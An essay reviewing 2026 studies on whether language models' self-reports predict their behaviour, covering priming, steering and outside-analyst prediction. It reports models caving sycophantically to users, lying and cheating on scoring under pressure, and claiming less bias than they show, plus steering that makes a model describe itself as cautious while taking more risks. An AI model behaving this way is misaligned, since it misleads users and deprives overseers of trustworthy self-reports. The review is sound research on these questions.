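A chatbot can describe its agreeableness correctly and still not behave as Han and colleagues expected. It might be warm towards users but stand by its view of a moral dilemma. Users in Zou and colleagues' study noticed when a prompt had made a chatbot disagreeable, so such prompts can change a chatbot's manner even if they don't change its yes-or-no answers. Vazire tested people's ratings of their own anxiety against their nervous behaviour, which is much closer to the trait than sycophancy is to agreeableness.

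People's questionnaire answers don't predict their behaviour in such tasks well either. *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) cites a review by Dang, King and Inzlicht that found correlations of only about 0 to .20 between self-reports and behavioural measures of the same thing, such as self-control.

An earlier experiment, in *Is Self-knowledge and Action Consistent or Not*, used tasks that corresponded more closely to the self-reports. The researchers paired each of 180 questionnaire statements with an everyday scenario and two possible actions, one that fitted the statement and one that contradicted it. The ratings of the statements and the choices in the scenarios correlated at .22 on average in five language models and .78 in 16 people. GPT-4 had the highest correlation of the models, at .56.

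But saying what one would do in a scenario is still a self-report, which probably explains why people did so much better here than in the studies Dang and colleagues reviewed. So the low figure for models mainly shows that they answered two kinds of question inconsistently. A newer scenario study, *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), also found that self-reports often failed to rank models correctly.

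### Asking about one specific plan

Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, asked whether better questions would help predict what a chatbot does. They repeated the four tasks with 11 models and compared the Big Five with questions based on the theory of planned behaviour. The psychologist Icek Ajzen developed this theory, which holds that the best predictor of an action is the intention to perform that specific action. In people, such intentions correlate with behaviour at about .47.

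For each task, the researchers described two strategies, such as avoiding losses and seeking gains in the card game, but didn't tell the models to follow either. The models rated statements about each strategy, including "I intend to follow a loss-averse strategy consistently". They also rated whether the strategy was a good idea, whether others expected it of them and whether they could carry it out.

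Each model did this under 27 combinations of system prompt, temperature and random seed, which gave 54 ratings for the two strategies. The researchers scored how closely the model's behaviour matched each strategy and correlated these scores with the ratings. The model did the task either after the questionnaire in the same conversation or in a new conversation with no record of its answers.

The table shows the average correlations. The correlations for honesty use the models' ratings of whether a strategy was a good idea, and those for the other tasks use the models' stated intentions. The last column shows how similarly the models behaved in the two set-ups.

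| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations | Consistency of behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | .67 | .53 | .45 |
| Sycophancy | .47 | −.07 | −.02 |
| Risk-taking | .22 | .12 | .41 |
| Implicit bias | −.59 | −.66 | .98 |

Within one conversation, the correlations between self-reports and behaviour for honesty, sycophancy and risk-taking averaged .40, close to the human figure. The Big Five trait that best predicted behaviour in each of these tasks had a correlation of only .06 or .07. Of 88 correlations between a Big Five trait and a behaviour, 3 were significant, fewer than chance would usually produce. Two of those 3 were in the opposite direction to the one expected.

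#### Within one model or between models?

The Big Five's failure to predict task behavior is limited evidence about the SOKA model, because these correlations compare one chatbot with itself under different settings, whereas the SOKA model concerns differences between individuals. A chatbot's Big Five scores also changed only slightly between settings, and mostly at random. When the researchers repeated the questionnaire under the same settings, the two sets of scores correlated at only .01 to .10 within each chatbot. Random changes in a self-report can't predict behavior, even if the average score describes the chatbot well.

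Comparing the models' averages is closer to what the SOKA model requires. Models with higher self-reported neuroticism took fewer risks, as expected. Models with higher self-reported openness showed more implicit bias, the opposite of what the researchers expected from people. The other six combinations of trait and task showed no significant relationship. Kocielnik and colleagues suggest that self-reports could still help people choose between models, but one expected result in eight, from only 11 models, is weak support for that.

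### Why the conversation matters

A model's self-report and its behaviour can agree because training shaped both or because the questionnaire changed the behaviour. Kocielnik and colleagues call the first explanation common cause and the second priming.

Their data show strong priming. The table gives the models' average behaviour after different questionnaires.

| What came before the task | Gave in to the user | Cards turned over |
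|---|---|---|
| Questions about judging independently, or about avoiding losses | 0% | 8.1 |
| Questions about deferring to the user, or about seeking gains | 43% | 18.9 |
| Big Five questionnaire | 17% | 13.2 |
| No questionnaire | 55% | 8.9 |

Asking the models about independent judgement made them almost never give in. The Big Five questionnaire also changed what they did, although it mentions neither dilemmas nor card games. In a new conversation, the models again gave in more than half the time, whatever they had said about their independence.

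Schwitzgebel objected to Vazire's 2010 study that people may act to match what they have just said about themselves. This objection applies very well to sycophancy in chatbots. Suppose a man says that he always stands by his opinions, and a friend contradicts him a minute later. He may hold firm only because he remembers what he said. His answer then predicts his behaviour by influencing it, and will stop predicting it once he forgets. A chatbot's answer could influence its behaviour in the same way, but only until the conversation ends, because the chatbot then forgets what it said.

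The experiment doesn't show whether the models' own answers caused the priming or the questions alone were enough. Researchers could test this by keeping the questions in the conversation and replacing the answers with another model's.

When a self-report and the behaviour it predicts have a common cause, the match is more like self-knowledge, because the report carries information about a tendency that existed before anyone asked. For example, training a model to state its confidence carefully might also teach it to endorse doing so. Its self-report would then predict its behaviour even in a conversation where nobody had asked for one. But this wouldn't prove that the model had examined itself, since training could have taught it the behaviour and the description separately.

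#### How strong is the honesty result?

The correlation of .53 for honesty in separate conversations is the best evidence for a common cause, but it comes mostly from three models: Llama 3.3 70B (.97), Qwen3-235B (.95) and Claude Haiku 4.5 (.86). Seven of the others were at .15 or below. With all four tasks combined, only Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive correlation in separate conversations.

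The two honesty strategies, matching confidence to knowledge and keeping confidence stable, also weren't opposites. A model that knows its subject well can do both, so a preference for one doesn't clearly predict how the model will behave.

Kocielnik and colleagues tried to strengthen the link between self-reports and behaviour by giving the models 30 different personas, such as a bus driver who dislikes gossipy politicians. The self-reports became more consistent between conversations, but they still didn't predict behaviour in any model where they had failed to before. For honesty, the average correlation fell from .53 to .38.

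#### Why is implicit bias inverted?

Models rated unbiased sorting highly and then sorted words in line with stereotypes. Kocielnik and colleagues compare this to people whose efforts to suppress a bias make it stronger. A simpler explanation is that the models' behaviour hardly changed.

Suppose a model rates its intention to sort without bias at 6 out of 7 and its intention to sort by intuition at 2. It then sorts the words in the same stereotyped way both times. Its sorting matches the unbiased strategy poorly and the intuitive strategy well, so the higher rating goes with the poorer match. The correlation between rating and match is strongly negative, even though the model's intentions had no effect on its bias.

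Two other results support this explanation. The models' bias was almost identical in the two set-ups, with a consistency of .98. And when the researchers compared the raw bias scores under the two strategies, the negative relationship became slightly positive (.16).

The result therefore shows that models generally claim to be less biased than they are. It doesn't show that the models with the strongest claims are the most biased, because intentions and bias were almost unrelated when Kocielnik and colleagues compared the 11 models' averages. The SOKA model is about ranking, so a false claim that the models share matters less to it than the figure of −.66 suggests.

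### Would the SOKA model have predicted this?

Nobody rated these four behaviours for observability or evaluativeness in advance, so anyone classifying them now already knows the results. Still, it is fairly easy to tell which ones a user would notice. Giving in to an objection and turning over thirty cards are both obvious in a transcript. Implicit bias and misplaced confidence are harder to see because an observer has to compare many answers.

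If observability affected self-knowledge in chatbots as it does in people, chatbots should describe their own honesty and implicit bias relatively well. Their self-reports predicted their behavior best for honesty, but for implicit bias the relationship was in the wrong direction.

Evaluativeness doesn't predict the results any better. Risk-taking is probably the most neutral of the four traits, so the chatbots should have described it best, but the correlation in separate conversations was only .12. Sycophancy and prejudice are both undesirable, and the self-reports were poor, as the SOKA model predicts. But honesty, a desirable trait, is at least as evaluative, and it had the best result.

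The consistency of the behaviour is a better guide. The tasks rank in the same order by consistency as by the strength of the correlation in separate conversations, ignoring its sign. This makes sense, because a stable self-description can't track a behaviour that changes with whatever came earlier in the conversation. However, with only four tasks, the match could be a coincidence, and consistency doesn't explain why the correlation was positive for honesty and negative for implicit bias.

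We also can't use consistency to determine whether the chatbot or an observer is the better judge, since unstable behaviour is hard for anyone to predict. Neither Han and colleagues nor Kocielnik and colleagues collected observer ratings, so their studies cover only the chatbot's half of the SOKA model's comparison.

### Does an outsider predict better?

On nine tests, Blandfort and Pawar correlated models' estimates of their own behaviour in different situations with what the models did. The correlation shows whether a model could predict which situations bring out a behaviour.

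When the models had only a description of the situation, their predictions correlated with their behaviour at .04. Seeing the exact test questions raised this to .24. The correlation was slightly higher (.28) when the models answered the same question about "capable AI agents in general", and higher still (.35) for the average of other models' self-reports. The self-reports of the most advanced models, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, were no more accurate than those of smaller ones.

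In another comparison, Blandfort and Pawar gave each model a record of its own behaviour in some situations and asked it to predict the rest. They gave the same record to an outside analyst, Claude Sonnet 4. The analyst predicted better on average (.28 against .19), but the difference varied widely between tests.

| Behaviour | Model about itself | Outside analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Answering correctly | .10 | .19 |
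| Giving in to a user | .38 | .37 |
| Cheating on a task's scoring | .44 | .48 |
| Misuse under pressure | .20 | .35 |
| Lying under pressure | .21 | .66 |
| Demographic bias | −.16 | −.04 |

The large gap for lying looks like a blind spot of the kind Vazire describes. Both judges had the same evidence, and chatbots have probably learned to deny lying. The gap for misuse is in the same direction, and on that test the models also did much worse when asked about themselves than about AI agents in general (.06 against .43).

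The rest of the table fits less well. Demographic bias and cheating are also undesirable, yet the analyst had little advantage on either. Two tests of whether agents follow rules gave opposite results. The model did better on one (.15 against −.12) and the analyst did better on the other (.22 against .01). The analyst may also just be a better forecaster than the smaller models, although the models did no better when they read their own record than when they read another model's.

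Desirability may distort self-reports about some kinds of misconduct, but these tests provide no evidence that private information makes a chatbot's self-reports more accurate than an outsider's ratings. The tests also compare one model's behavior across situations, so they can't show whether an outsider would rank different chatbots more accurately than self-reports do.

### Changing the model from the inside

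A prompt that changes the self-report but not the behaviour might be a poor prompt. To rule this out, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, changed the models' internal activity directly by steering, which adds a pattern of activity linked to some tendency, much as Lindsey planted concepts. Steering can add the same pattern while the model fills in a questionnaire and while it plays a game.

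Four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters played the card game and a balloon game, in which each pump earns more but may burst the balloon. The models also answered a Big Five questionnaire and one about their willingness to take risks.

The researchers derived one pattern from a model's own choices, by comparing its internal activity when it favoured many cards with its activity when it favoured few. They derived the other three from text: instructions to take risks in the game, descriptions of someone who loves risk, and a Big Five profile typical of risk-takers.

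The table shows the typical size of each effect, measured in standard deviations of the effects that random patterns produced. The researchers counted an effect as real if it exceeded about 3.5 standard deviations.

| Source of the pattern | Effect on risk-taking | Effect on self-report |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own choices | 42.1 | 1.8 |
| Instructions for the game | 6.2 | 6.9 or 33.4, depending on the questionnaire |
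| Descriptions of a risk-lover | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| Big Five profile | 0.4 | 8.9 |

Patterns from the models' own choices had by far the largest effect on behaviour and almost none on the self-report. Descriptions of personality strongly affected the self-report but barely changed behaviour. Only the instructions affected both, and much of their effect on behaviour came from cues about quantity, such as "Flip as many cards as possible". After the researchers removed such cues and other shortcuts, 32% of the behavioural effect remained, too little to distinguish from the effect of random patterns.

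The patterns that changed behaviour were also nearly at right angles to those that changed self-reports, so moving a model along one hardly moved it along the other. Removing the part of a pattern that overlapped with the other kind left 92% to 102% of its effect. When Kocielnik and colleagues combined the two kinds to make a model both take more risks and report more risk-taking, they succeeded in 91% of attempts. When they reversed the self-report part, reports and behaviour moved in opposite directions in 69% to 89% of attempts, depending on the model, so a chatbot could describe itself as cautious while taking more risks.

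This is evidence against the idea that a model bases its self-report on the internal states behind its choices. If it did, a change in those states that greatly altered how it played should also have changed how it described itself.

However, the self-reports covered risk-taking in general, and the behavioural patterns were very narrow. A pattern taken from one game kept only 7% of its effect in the other. Someone who starts playing cards recklessly but takes no more risks than before elsewhere has little reason to call herself a risk-taker. Kocielnik and colleagues didn't ask the models how many cards they expected to turn over, which would have been a fairer test of whether their self-reports reflected the change.

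The separation between self-reports and behaviour may not be permanent either. Betley and colleagues, cited by Kocielnik and colleagues, found that models trained on risky choices began to describe themselves as risk-seeking. Ordinary training can evidently change behaviour and self-description together, even if adding a single pattern to a small model doesn't.

### What this means for the four accounts

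The full-transfer account fits these results worst. It predicts that chatbots have an advantage over observers on neutral traits that are hard to see, but models' predictions of their own behaviour were no more accurate than answers to a question about AI agents in general. The steering results also suggest that, at least in small models, the states behind risky choices don't inform the self-report. Honesty is the most promising exception, but it isn't a neutral trait, only a few models showed the effect, and nobody checked whether an observer could have done as well.

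The desirability-only account can explain why the models claimed to be unbiased and predicted their own lying poorly. It less easily explains why self-reports predicted honesty, a highly desirable trait, comparatively well, and risk-taking, a fairly neutral one, badly.

The text-source account fits the widest range of results. Personality descriptions, whether given in a prompt or as a steering pattern, changed what models said about themselves far more than what they did. If models answer from general knowledge of how AI assistants behave, that would also explain why asking a model about itself gives no better predictions than asking it about AI agents in general. But these studies test the account only weakly, because none of them measured how the training text describes each model. To explain the honesty result, the account's supporters would have to show that the text describes three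 of the models accurately and most of the others inaccurately.

Sycophancy gives some support to the no-trait account, because a tendency that varies from 0% to 55% depending on an earlier questionnaire is hard to call a trait. The steering study also found little sign of a general preference for risk. Implicit bias, however, stayed almost the same in every conversation.

Newer models also have recognisable habits. In *AgentHabit*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) had 18 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, carry out 86 everyday tasks, and recorded 23 habits, such as when a model asks the user questions. Each model's pattern of habits remained recognisable when the researchers compared entirely different sets of tasks. Most of these habits are visible and fairly neutral, so under the SOKA model the chatbots should have described them well. But their self-reports matched their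 most common behaviour on only about half of the 23 habits.
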